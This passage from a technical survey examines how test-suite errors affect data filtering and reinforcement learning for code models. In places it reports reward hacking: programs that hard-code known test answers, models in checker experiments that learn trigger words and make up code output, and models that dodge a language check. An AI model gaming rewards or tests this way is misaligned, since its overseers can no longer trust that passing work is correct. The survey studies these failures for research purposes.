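| FALCON's fixed rules | 97% | 2% |
| FALCON with GPT-5.2 for unclear cases | 99.8% | 3% |

Using GPT-5.2 to read the code was far less accurate than using FALCON with the same model, and it cost about 14 times as much. But the comparison uses CWEval's own attack inputs, so it doesn't account for the cost of writing attacks or the chance that FALCON's scripts miss a flaw.

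Le and colleagues also tested whether the checks lead to better programs. They had GPT-5.4 Mini revise its CWEval programs over five rounds, using feedback from one check at a time. With feedback from a model that read the code, the share of programs that passed the model's security check rose by 16 points, but the share that passed CWEval's hidden functional and security tests didn't change. With feedback from FALCON, the share that passed the hidden tests rose from 61% to 87%.

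FALCON helped much less on whole software projects. With GPT-5.4, it raised the share of SusVibes tasks passing both sets of tests from 20.3% to 25.3%, averaged over three agent programs. Warning the agent isn't enough either. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness to avoid, the share passing both sets rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, but the share passing the functional tests fell slightly.

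### Faulty reasoning beside correct code

Many training examples include the reasoning the model wrote before its program. Suppose the model reasons in the block problem that the largest sum can never be negative, but its code correctly starts `best` at the first number. The program passes, and fine-tuning on the whole response also trains the model on the false claim.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are They All Good?*, measured how often models write passing code after wrong reasoning. Three early reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, each attempted 341 tasks from real software projects, and 210 of the 1,023 resulting programs passed the tests. The reasoning was wrong in 11.9% of those 210 cases, or about 25. Zhang and colleagues think the models corrected the mistakes while writing the code. Conversely, 18.5% of programs with correct reasoning failed. Filtering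 training data by test results alone would therefore keep some wrong reasoning and discard some correct reasoning.

The figures may differ for current models and for contest problems, but studies in other fields have found the same weakness in filtering by final answers. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), a model answered medical questions before and after distillation (training on another model's outputs). On questions it got right both times, the share of wrong reasoning steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%.

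Tests also don't check how the reasoning was written, which can affect its value as training data. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training on mathematical reasoning from models that had seen the answer led to a score 16.2 points lower on the benchmark MATH-500 than training on reasoning from models that hadn't. Much of the harm came from reasoning that stated the known answer early instead of deriving it. A pipeline that shows a model the reference solution and asks for an explanation could have the same problem, even if the resulting program passes every test. Hiding the solution avoids this risk, but the model will then solve fewer problems.

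A pipeline can also score the reasoning directly. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, trained a second model to do this, using pairs in which one piece of reasoning was deliberately better than the other. During reinforcement learning, a response gets credit for its reasoning only if its program passes all the tests, so good-sounding reasoning can't make up for wrong code. The code-writing model averaged 58.5% on coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9% when only the format and the test results counted.

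The scoring model was not very reliable. On 219 pairs that people had checked, it picked the better reasoning 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, reached 66.9%. The method also requires training the scoring model and running it during reinforcement learning.

*The Imitation Game* (2026) compares reasoning with checkpoints from a program's execution, so it doesn't need a learned judge. With Qwen3-8B, this raised the average score on general reasoning by 5.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a pass/fail reward. The method works when the reasoning follows the steps of a program, but it can't check an argument about why an algorithm is correct.

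### Readability and unneeded code

Tests don't distinguish a clear program from a confusing one that does the same thing. A solution to the block problem could sort a copy of the list and never use it, or store the list's length in a variable named `maximum`, and its output would still be right. A model trained on many such examples may learn to write code that is harder for people to maintain.

Automatic style checkers find unused variables and similar faults with very little compute. A pipeline can find other unneeded code by deleting one statement at a time and rerunning the tests, but a program with 50 statements needs about 50 runs of the test suite. This method is also risky when the tests are weak. For example, if no test has an all-negative list, it could delete the code that handles one.

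Readability is harder to measure because people disagree about it. A model can compare two passing programs, but each comparison requires a model call, and training on its preferences could encourage superficial habits such as too many comments. Text outside the program is easier to deal with. In the example where a correct program came with unrelated code about Android permissions, keeping only the correct program would have solved the problem, though it would also have removed any useful explanation in the rest of the response.

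### Answers fitted to known tests

A model that has seen some of the tests can write a program that hard-codes their answers. For the block problem, the program could print 6 when the list is 2, −5, 4, −1, 3 and use a faulty method for every other list. Such a program is wrong, so tests the model hasn't seen can expose it.

Programs can also pass the tests by luck. If a problem has five tests with yes-or-no answers, a program that in effect guesses each answer has a one in 32 chance of passing all five. Among 16 such programs, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. Li and colleagues required at least five tests and two different outputs for their evaluation problems, so their rule would allow this problem. With 40 tests, one such program's chance of passing falls to about one in a trillion.

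For contest problems, the remedy is to run each passing program on new inputs from the generator and compare its outputs with the reference solution's, which takes only a few extra runs per program. In a software repository, someone usually has to write the new tests and check that they don't require details the issue leaves open.

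## Whether filtering by tests improves fine-tuning data

Filtering by tests makes a training set more accurate, but it also makes the set smaller and changes the mix of problems in it. A comparison of filtered and unfiltered data measures the value of correctness only if it holds size and problem mix constant, which the best-known comparison did not do.

### A model that learned more from failing programs

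Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCodeReasoning*, had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write Python solutions to contest problems. For 445,618 of the responses, the problem came from CodeContests and had tests. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on all of these responses, on the 151,251 whose programs passed, and on an equal number whose programs failed. The scores are the percentage of single attempts that solved a problem, known as pass@1:

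| Training set | Samples | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.59 |
| Passing programs only | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.34 |
| Failing programs only | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.53 |

The model trained on failing programs beat the one trained on passing programs by 5.3 points on LiveCodeBench, and the two were practically equal on CodeContests. Ahmad and colleagues found that the failing programs came from harder problems, and suggested that a smaller model can learn from a strong model's attempt at a hard problem even when the program is wrong. They released their dataset without filtering it by tests.

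The full set was also three times as large as the other two, which could explain its lead over the passing programs even if the wrong answers didn't help. The failing and passing sets had the same number of samples, so sample count can't explain the lead of the failing programs. However, Ahmad and colleagues also found that models write much more reasoning for hard problems, so the failing set probably contained more text, which could be an advantage. When *X-Coder* compared ways to choose 50,000 tasks from a pool of 200,000, choosing those that led to the longest reasoning worked better than choosing at random or by a model's difficulty ratings.

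Some of the programs that failed may also have been correct. This is an inference, since the experiment had no independent check, but the CodeContests tests reject many correct programs. About 34% of the samples passed. If the tests accepted 85% of the correct programs and none of the wrong ones, 9% of the failures would be correct. If they accepted only 65% of the correct programs, 28% of the failures would be. The true share could be lower, because some wrong programs pass and because Ahmad and colleagues describe the failing set as samples that fail all tests, which may mean that each sample failed every test. A faulty test suite can also reject every program for a problem, which removes that problem from the passing set.

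### Why passing programs come from easy problems

Even perfect tests would change the mix of problems, because a model passes more often on the ones it finds easy. The split between easy and hard can be wide. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter model almost always solved about 40% of the problems in a maths collection and almost never solved about 18%. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems with that split ten times each, and the tests make no mistakes:

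| Problems | Attempts that are right | Samples | Passing | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 easy | 95% | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| 42 medium | 50% | 420 | 210 | 210 |
| 18 hard | 5% | 180 | 9 | 171 |

Hard problems account for 18% of all samples, 43% of the failing samples, and only 1.5% of the passing ones. A model trained on the passing samples would be trained almost entirely on problems that the model that generated the samples could already solve.

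He and colleagues' second use of DeepSeek-R1 shows the cost of losing those problems. He and colleagues collected one C++ solution for each of 46,600 problems and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B either on all of them or on the 13,000 that passed their tests. With only one solution per problem, the filter removed 72% of the problems along with the samples. The table gives pass@1 on 105 LiveCodeBench problems:

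| Training set | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 9.6 | 2.5 | 17.0 |
| 13,000 passing | 77.1 | 29.2 | 1.8 | 25.2 |
| All 46,600 | 83.7 | 44.6 | 6.5 | 32.9 |

The filtered set improved the model on easy and medium problems but not on hard ones. Hugging Face trained a similar model, OlympicCoder-7B, on about 100,000 samples from only 10,000 problems. It scored 25.8 overall, about the same as the model trained on 13,000 samples. The number of different problems therefore seems to matter more than the number of samples.

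A maths experiment in *Hint Tuning* (2026) has the same weakness. Training on 1,000 unfiltered solutions gave better results than training on only the 421 correct ones, with scores of 50.0% against 43.3% on one contest and 53.3% against 33.3% on another. Each contest has 30 problems, so the gaps are two and six problems. *Hint Tuning* attributes the result to useful reasoning in the wrong solutions, but the filtered set was also less than half the size and was missing most of the long solutions to difficult problems.

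### Comparisons on the same problems

To separate correctness from difficulty, He and colleagues ran another experiment with Qwen3-4B's own programs. The model attempted each problem five times, and they kept the 4,989 problems on which at least one program passed and at least one failed. They then built three training sets with one response per problem: a passing one, a failing one, or one picked at random. Pass@5 and pass@10 are the percentages of problems that the model solves at least once in five or ten attempts:

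| Training set | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | 52.0 | 56.2 |
| Passing | 36.0 | 55.2 | 60.0 |
| Failing | 34.0 | 48.4 | 54.9 |
| Random | 32.8 | 50.9 | 57.1 |

With the problems held constant, fine-tuning on passing programs worked better than fine-tuning on failing ones on all three measures. But all three training sets lowered pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Fine-tuning helped only when the model had several tries.

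The benchmark had only 105 problems, so each problem is worth almost one point. The random set mixes passing and failing programs, so it should score between the other two, but it had the lowest pass@1. Gaps of one or two points here are probably noise. The five-point gap in pass@10 is better evidence, although it amounts to about five problems and each set had only one training run.

*X-Coder* found a larger benefit with a strong teacher. Fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model on 64,000 solutions that passed its verification gave a LiveCodeBench score of 53.4, compared with 47.0 for 64,000 raw solutions. The human check found that about one in eight verified solutions was wrong, so a filter doesn't need to be perfect to help. However, part of the 6.4-point difference could come from the problems if the raw set included ambiguous tasks that the verification would have discarded.

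*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), which trains a model to write solutions that differ from its earlier ones, reports smaller benefits. Keeping only training programs that passed their tests raised pass@1 on all three benchmarks by more than chance would explain. The filter barely changed the share of problems the model solved at least once in many attempts, whereas He and colleagues found that filtering helped mainly with repeated attempts.

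### What a wrong program costs

The most careful measurements come from Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*. They lightly fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 300 solutions to introductory problems from APPS, after which it solved 20.4% of 470 problems that they had set aside. The model then attempted 1,500 training problems eight times each. From its programs they built three sets of 1,300 and trained on each with eight random seeds:

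- Programs that passed every test raised the score to 25.5%.
- Programs that passed at least half the tests, but not all, raised it by 2.1 points.
- Programs with valid syntax that failed at least one test left it unchanged, and lowered the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 3.2 points.

The sets still covered somewhat different problems. When Zhou and colleagues used only the 173 problems that all three covered, fully passing programs remained 3.3 points ahead of the partly passing ones.

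They then varied precision directly. They kept the problems and the number of samples fixed and replaced some of the passing programs with failing ones for problems already in the set. If G is the gain from a set in which every program passes, and π is the share that pass, the results fit a simple rule:

gain ≈ π × G.

| Share of programs that pass | Measured gain (points) | Gain under the rule |
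|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 87.5% | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| 75% | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 25% | 1.9 | 1.8 |

These results are averages over 23 training seeds, so they are much more reliable than a comparison of single runs. They also suggest that a moderately accurate filter is worth having, because a set that was half wrong still gave half the gain.

Another test suggests that wrong programs do harm beyond taking the place of correct ones. When Zhou and colleagues replaced a quarter of the correct programs with extra copies of the remaining ones, the score didn't measurably change. When they replaced them with wrong programs instead, the score fell by 2.6 points.

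Rejecting correct programs had almost no effect on the score in the same setting. Zhou and colleagues sampled 48 programs per problem, hid three quarters of the correct ones, and filled the training set from the correct ones that remained. The score changed by 0.03 points, while making a quarter of the training set wrong programs lowered it by 1.6 points. Strict tests are therefore the better choice for fine-tuning when a developer has plenty of samples.

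But this experiment spread the rejections evenly, so every problem stayed in the training set. Real test suites often reject nearly every correct program for some problems and few for others, as Wang and colleagues found in CodeContests. Filtering with such suites removes whole problems, which is what hurt the filtered sets in the DeepSeek-R1 experiments.

In these experiments, a program counted as correct if it passed the APPS tests, which many wrong programs also pass. The set with 100% precision therefore contained some wrong programs. The evaluation problems presumably had tests of similar quality, so the measured gains are in passing such tests, and the true relation between correctness and learning could be somewhat different.

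In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues used a filter that needs no expected outputs. They had a 14-billion-parameter model write complete projects for the Godot game engine and kept 67 that started without errors. Training on these raised the share of new projects that started cleanly from 8.8% to 13.6%. A weaker check that ignored most errors accepted 887 of 888 projects, and training on 67 of those resulted in a share of 8.6%, no better than before training.

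### Looser filters

Accepting programs that pass only some of their tests provides more samples, but a larger share of them are wrong. In one version, Zhou and colleagues accepted every program that passed at least half of its tests, and this came one point behind the strict rule. *UCoder* (2025) found that keeping programs with an execution success rate of at least 50% didn't reliably beat choosing at random. Choosing programs whose outputs agreed with those of other programs did better, by 6.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter model and 13.9 points with a 32-billion-parameter model on one benchmark.

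Strict filtering can make the data worse when the tests are wrong. If one expected output is wrong, a rule that allows a single failure can be more accurate than one that allows none. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) reports that requiring a program to pass every model-written test discards useful data, and that relaxing the rule recovers some of it. The paper also reports results from using a language model as the judge, without running any tests. Training on the programs it approved worked about as well as training on those that passed a structured test suite, and better than training on those that passed a minimal suite.

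### Whether a strong teacher's mistakes are useful

Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on its own programs, whereas Ahmad and colleagues used long reasoning from a much stronger teacher. A strong teacher's wrong answer may contain mostly sound reasoning with one error at the end, so such samples plausibly do less harm.

*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) compared fine-tuning on correct maths solutions with fine-tuning on a mixture of correct and incorrect ones, using balanced sets. Overall there was no significant difference. For easy training problems, correct solutions led to a higher score on the 2024 AIME, a US maths contest (45.0% against 40.2%). For hard problems, the mixture led to slightly higher scores on both the AIME (47.3% against 45.6%) and LiveCodeBench (26.9% against 25.8%). The researchers decided not to filter their data, 88% of which they had labelled hard.

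The advantage on hard problems is too small to be strong evidence, since the AIME has 30 problems a year and 1.7 points is about half a problem. The result is still a reason to doubt that a wrong solution to a hard problem is as harmful as the wrong programs in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. However, *X-Coder* also used long reasoning from strong teachers, and its verified solutions were clearly better than its raw ones. The loss of hard problems therefore explains the *OpenCodeReasoning* result better than any special value in wrong answers does.

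### Keeping hard problems in the training set

The simplest way to filter programs without losing so many hard problems is to keep the same number of passing programs for each problem. In the example with 100 problems, keeping one program per problem would give 89 samples on average, because about seven of the 18 hard problems would have at least one pass in ten attempts. Hard problems would then supply 8% of the set instead of 1.5%. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), keeping one accepted solution per maths question gave better results than keeping them all, even though it left less data. *rStar-Coder* keeps the fastest program for each invented problem.

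This frees room in the training set for new problems. When *X-Coder* held the training set at 64,000 samples, one solution to each of 64,000 problems worked better than four to each of 16,000, which worked better than eight to each of 8,000.

Another method is to make more attempts at hard problems. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes two attempts at every maths problem, ten more at those still unsolved, and a hundred at any that remain. In the example, a hundred attempts would produce at least one correct program for nearly all of the 18 hard problems. *DRIVE* (2025) instead duplicates its hard contest problems in the training data, which gives them more weight without extra sampling but adds no new solutions.

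Extra attempts at each problem help only if the tests are good, because more attempts don't make a passing program more likely to be correct. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, raising the number of attempts per problem from eight to 32 added 1.6 points when programs had to pass every test, but had no detectable effect when the filter selected programs that passed only some of the tests.

A developer can also remove problems that are too easy. *SWE-Master* (2026) dropped repository tasks on which every attempt passed or every attempt failed. The trained model resolved 57.8% of issues, compared with 54.2% when the training data was chosen at random from all passing attempts. Tasks that always failed had no passing attempts to contribute in either case, so the improvement must come from leaving out the tasks that always passed.

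None of these methods helps with a problem that the model never solves. *rStar-Coder* samples 16 solutions to each expert-written problem and normally keeps only those that pass the tests, but if none passes, it keeps all 16 because some may contain useful steps. An unsolved problem then supplies 16 failed samples, while a problem solved four times supplies only four, so the hardest problems get the most weight. Keeping one or two failed solutions would keep the problem in the training data with less risk.

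The rule makes more sense for expert-written problems than for invented ones. An expert-written problem with a reference solution is known to be solvable, so 16 failures probably mean it is hard or has faulty tests. An invented problem that no attempt solves may be impossible. *X-Coder* therefore discards an invented task if GPT-5 fails every attempt, which removed about 37% of its tasks.

*rStar-Coder* shows that better test inputs improve the filter, though it doesn't compare models trained with and without the unverified solutions. For 150,000 invented problems, the researchers ran the same mutual verification with inputs from their generators and with inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly. Fine-tuning on the set verified with the generators' inputs gave 44.6 on LiveCodeBench and 12.6 on its hard problems, compared with 42.9 and 10.6 for the set verified with GPT-4o's inputs.

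## What test errors do to reinforcement learning

Experiments on how test errors affect reinforcement learning seem to disagree. Some found that high error rates in the rewards did little harm, while in others an error that was rare at first ruined the model. Much of the difference depends on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern that the model can learn.

### How a wrong program gets reinforced

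A widely used training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares programs for the same problem with each other. The model writes a group of programs, often eight, and each gets a reward r of 1 or 0. The method then calculates each program's advantage:

advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and programs with a negative advantage less likely, and the effect grows with the size of the advantage. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

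Suppose a model writes eight wrong programs for the block problem. Seven fail, but the one that starts `best` at 0 passes because the suite has no all-negative list. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The passing program gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.33, or about +2.65, and the other seven get about −0.38 each. Perfect tests would have rejected all eight programs and left the model unchanged.

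The same test error has a different effect if some of the other programs are correct:

| The other seven programs | Faulty program's advantage with these tests | With perfect tests |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong, and all fail | +2.65 | 0 |
| Three correct, four that fail | +1.00 | −0.77 |
| All correct | 0 | −2.65 |

On a hard problem, the error teaches the model the bug. On an easy one, it stops the model from unlearning it.

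False negatives also harm training. If only one of the eight programs is correct and the tests reject it, all the advantages are 0 and the model loses a rare chance to learn. If two are correct and the tests reject one, the rejected program gets an advantage of −0.38, so training makes that correct program less likely.

### Why random errors weaken the signal

The simplest model of test errors treats them as random. Every correct program has the same chance of passing, the TPR, and every wrong program has the same chance of failing, the TNR. The average reward is then TPR for a correct program and 1 − TNR for a wrong one. The difference is

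J = TPR − (1 − TNR) = TPR + TNR − 1,

which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for perfect tests and 0 for tests that pass correct and wrong programs equally often.

If a share p of the programs is correct, the average reward over all of them is (1 − TNR) + pJ. Subtracting this from the average reward of each kind of program gives

- (1 − p)J for a correct program
- −pJ for a wrong program.

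With perfect tests, these values would be 1 − p and −p. Random errors therefore multiply both by J. A suite with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.90 has a J of 0.85, so it keeps 85% of the signal. As Gupta and Joshi point out, this scaling is exact only before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which test errors also change. The division doesn't affect the sign, so the model should still improve if J is positive and get worse if it is negative.

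Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested this prediction by flipping verdicts at random. They trained the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight programs per group, and evaluated it on 594 others. It solved about 12.8% of these before training. The results after training are averages over five runs:

| J | Wrong programs that pass | Correct programs that fail | Problems solved |
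|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The model improved whenever J was positive, hardly changed when J was 0 and almost completely failed when J was slightly negative. Part of that failure may have come from the response length limit, since Rad and colleagues note that a deteriorating model can write responses that exceed the limit and get no reward.

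Their theory also predicts that any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy as perfect tests, only more slowly. At a J of 0.5, training would take roughly twice as many steps. The experiment was too short to confirm this. After 1,410 steps, the model trained with a J of 0.7 was still 2.2 points behind the one trained with perfect verdicts.

At the same J, false positives reduce performance by 1.4 points more than false negatives. The standard deviation may explain some of this difference. On a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, with groups of eight, a correct program's advantage exceeds a wrong one's by 0.75 on average if 70% of correct programs fail the tests, and by 0.60 if 70% of wrong programs pass instead. By this calculation, false positives do more harm on hard problems, but false negatives do more harm once the model solves a problem more than half of the time.

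The thousands of CodeContests problems whose original tests rejected nearly every correct program were useless for training because their J was between −0.1 and 0.1.

### How much random error a model tolerates

How well training tolerates random test errors depends on whether they affect a whole group of programs or single programs. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models with eight and nine billion parameters on 374 MBPP problems and evaluated them on 90 others. The reward was the share of a problem's three tests that a program passed. In some runs, they flipped all the results for a randomly chosen group, and in others only the results for single programs or tests.

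Flipping every reward in up to 15% of groups kept the best score within two points of the score with correct rewards. This fits the theory, because flipping a whole group's rewards reverses all its advantages. The updates from 15% of groups then cancel those from another 15%, so the average update keeps 70% of its size and still points in the right direction.

Flipping 10% of the results separately lowered performance more, by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This is probably because separate flips can give equally bad programs different rewards. If all eight programs fail every test, flipping the whole group gives them all the same reward, so the model learns nothing. If each program has a separate 10% chance of a flip, there is a 57% chance that at least one is wrongly rewarded. If exactly one program is wrongly rewarded, its advantage is +2.65.

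These figures are approximate. Plesner and colleagues ran each separate-flip setting only once or twice per model and compared each run's best score, which favours runs with lucky peaks. The evaluation has only 90 problems, so one percentage point is less than one problem.

Tolerance of reward errors also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe maths experiments by Lv and colleagues that flipped the rewards for whole questions. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

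### Errors that repeat

Real test suites make systematic errors. Suppose a suite for the block problem has a TNR of 90%. If its errors were random, the program that starts `best` at 0 would pass about one time in ten, and training would make the model less likely to write it because correct programs pass far more often. But if the suite has no all-negative list, this program passes every time, and the TNR can still be 90% if the other wrong programs always fail. The faulty program then gets the same reward as a correct one, so more training won't remove it.

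Tests can also repeatedly reject correct programs. If the position problem has no checker, a program that prints `3 3` for the list 1, −1, 1 fails every time because the reference prints `1 3`. A model can adapt by learning to break ties the way the reference does, unless the suite rejects every correct program.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with ones that a model can learn to trigger or avoid. They used arithmetic instead of code, because the right answer is then always known. The questions were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Two models trained for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and a checker that contained a deliberate error. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were right on 500 new questions:

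| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Half of wrong answers pass at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Half of correct answers fail at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Correct answers fail if they contain a common formula symbol | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Answers within 10% of the right value pass | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Every response containing "Certainly" passes | 64.3 | 54.3 |
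| Every response containing "python" passes | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Before training, the models scored 20.6 and 16.2. They could easily avoid the formula symbol, so that error had little effect. Even rejecting every answer in English only delayed training, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that caused errors in the language detector.

The errors that accepted wrong answers did much more harm. With the 10% tolerance, nearly every answer passed after about 50 steps, so the advantages were almost all 0 and the models stopped improving.

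The two trigger words had very different effects because the models learned the behaviour that usually accompanies each word. With "Certainly", they began with that word and mostly solved the problem properly. With "python", they wrote code and made up its output. Each made-up answer earned the full reward, so the "python" models gradually lost the ability to calculate.

According to Egashira and colleagues, a trigger is dangerous when the model already produces it fairly often and responses that contain it are worse than average. They tested this with dozens of three-word phrases. Rewarding "reason step by", which appeared in 12.8% of responses, led a model to repeat its instructions instead of answering. Rewarding "let me verify", which was less than half as common, did no harm, although responses containing it were also worse than average.

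A checker's error rate at the start of training is a poor guide to how much its errors will harm the trained model. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it were worse. It steadily pushed them to guess too high or too low.

Two remedies worked in these experiments. When "python" earned a false reward only half the time, the models didn't learn to exploit it. Using a perfect checker at every tenth step largely repaired the milder failures, but preventing the "python" collapse required one at every second step.

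Because the researchers chose the triggers, the experiments show what repeated errors can do but not how often real test suites cause such failures. The closest result for code comes from Plesner and colleagues, who had a language model judge whether programs would pass each test instead of running the programs. With a four-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score reached 0.871. Each result comes from one run, and a model that guesses test results is easier to exploit than a program that runs the tests.

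### A comparison with real test errors

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examines how ordinary gaps in a test suite affect reinforcement learning by training the same model with two sets of tests for the same problems. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing its design and criterion for success before seeing the results.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks. One group of runs used the original MBPP tests for the reward, about three per task. The other group used only the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task. Each group had five runs of 400 steps, with eight programs per task. Everything else was the same. Zhang evaluated all the models on 128 other MBPP tasks and 164 HumanEval+ tasks, using the extra tests for both groups.

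The original tests made training look more successful than it was. Reward was 8.37 percentage points higher in the runs that used them than in the runs that used the extra tests. But the models trained with the extra tests were only 0.20 points better on the evaluation tasks. The 90% confidence interval for that difference is −0.42 to 0.74, well below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss.

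The 1.5-point limit was generous, though, because training raised scores by only about two points in total, and a loss that large would have erased most of the gain. The result rules out a large absolute loss, but the models could still have lost a substantial share of the gain, since 0.74 points, the top of the interval, is more than a third of it.

### What the false positives contained

A program counted as a false positive in this experiment if it passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these programs from the main runs and judged 47.6% to be wrong. Most of the rest failed because an extra test was faulty, an input broke the task's rules, the task didn't specify a convention or the program hit a resource limit. Many programs come from the same few tasks, so the true share of wrong programs could plausibly be between 36% and 61%.

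The estimate also depends on which failures are excused. It fell from 68.8% to 59.9% and then to 47.6% as Zhang added rules for faulty tests. The comparison is therefore between two imperfect suites, and the extra tests sometimes penalised correct programs. About 1.4% of the programs rewarded under the extra tests failed the original ones. However, the evaluation used the same kind of tests as the stricter runs, which should have favoured those runs.

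The false positives were concentrated on certain tasks, and a check that took little compute found most of those tasks before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This identified 77 tasks with weak tests. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on these tasks were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. About half of all false positives came from 18 tasks, although the extra tests were faulty in some of them.

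In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive. Only false positives were reinforced in these groups, as in the example with the advantage of +2.65. If the model had been learning to exploit the tests, such groups should have become more common, but they didn't. The share of rewarded programs that were false positives also stayed near 15% across all groups.

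The model seems to have kept its old mistakes instead of learning new ones. Zhang sampled programs from untrained models on 11 tasks that produced many false positives. On nine of them, the programs that passed the original tests gave the typical wrong output at least as often before training as after. On the task with the most false positives, all 55 of the truly wrong programs were different, so the model hadn't settled on a single program that passed the tests.

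### How far the MBPP result reaches

Zhang repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Both models lost less than 1.5 points on the evaluation tasks as a whole, and the early check again predicted where false positives would appear. The truly wrong share was 45.4% for the deepseek-coder model and 62.8% for the Llama model, though Zhang examined the Llama model's programs less thoroughly.

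These two models also trained for 800 steps, in three new runs per test suite. The share of groups in which only false positives passed didn't grow. For the DeepSeek model, this is good evidence that exploitation wasn't increasing. The Llama results varied more, and for that model the experiment would have missed a rise of about four percentage points 63% of the time.

Signs of harm on some evaluation tasks were inconsistent. On 47 tasks with weak original tests, Qwen models trained with the extra tests finished 1.60 points ahead of those trained without them. For the DeepSeek model, runs with the extra tests finished 1.39 points behind. Zhang did this analysis after seeing the data, and five tasks accounted for 60% of the Qwen gap.

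The main limitation is the experiment's small scale. All three models have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, the tasks are short, and even the longer runs used the same 250 tasks. With five runs per suite, the experiment could easily miss a true difference of less than 1.5 points. GRPO can only reinforce programs that the model sometimes writes, and a larger model may find ways to pass weak tests that these models never produce.

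### Better tests for contest problems

Contest problems are harder than MBPP tasks, so a larger share of the programs that pass weak tests is wrong. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems that are in both HardTests and TACO. One model got its rewards from the HardTests suites and the other from the TACO suites, both under the all-or-nothing rule. From the first 100 steps of each run, the researchers chose the version with the highest validation reward and evaluated it on 105 LiveCodeBench problems:

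| Tests used for the reward | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 38.5 | 56.2 |
| TACO | 37.0 | 57.1 |
| HardTests | 39.4 | 64.8 |

The model trained with HardTests led by 2.5 points on single attempts, or between two and three problems. Its 7.6-point lead in pass@10, about eight problems, is better evidence that the tests mattered. But only one model was trained with each suite, so some of the lead could be luck.

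The gain may come from catching more wrong programs or from accepting more correct ones, since HardTests also has a higher TPR than TACO, which lacks checkers. The comparison can't separate the two effects.

Average J wouldn't have reliably predicted the result either. It is about 0.80 for TACO and 0.78 for HardTests, based on the rates that Shi and colleagues measured on human submissions to problems that use ordinary output comparison. Those averages leave out problems that need a checker, and they give little information about which mistakes Qwen3-4B makes.

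Wang and colleagues used DAPO to train a much larger reasoning model, with 32 billion parameters, on the same problems, once with the CodeContests tests and once with the CodeContests+ tests. The cleaned dataset has 11,690 problems. They report a clear advantage for CodeContests+ during training. This fits the theory, since much of the advantage could come from the thousands of problems whose J had been close to 0.

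### Reconciling the results

Most of these findings are compatible once the kind of error is taken into account:

| Kind of error | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A busy machine causes an occasional timeout | Slower learning, and a lower score if training ends early |
| Repeated rejection that the model can avoid | The tests accept only one way of breaking ties | A delay while the model adapts |
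| Repeated rejection that it can't avoid | Every correct program fails | Nothing useful to learn from the problem |
| Repeated acceptance of a bug in one problem | No test has an all-negative list | The model keeps the bug |
| Repeated acceptance of the same trick in many problems | Any response containing "python" passes | The trick can take over |

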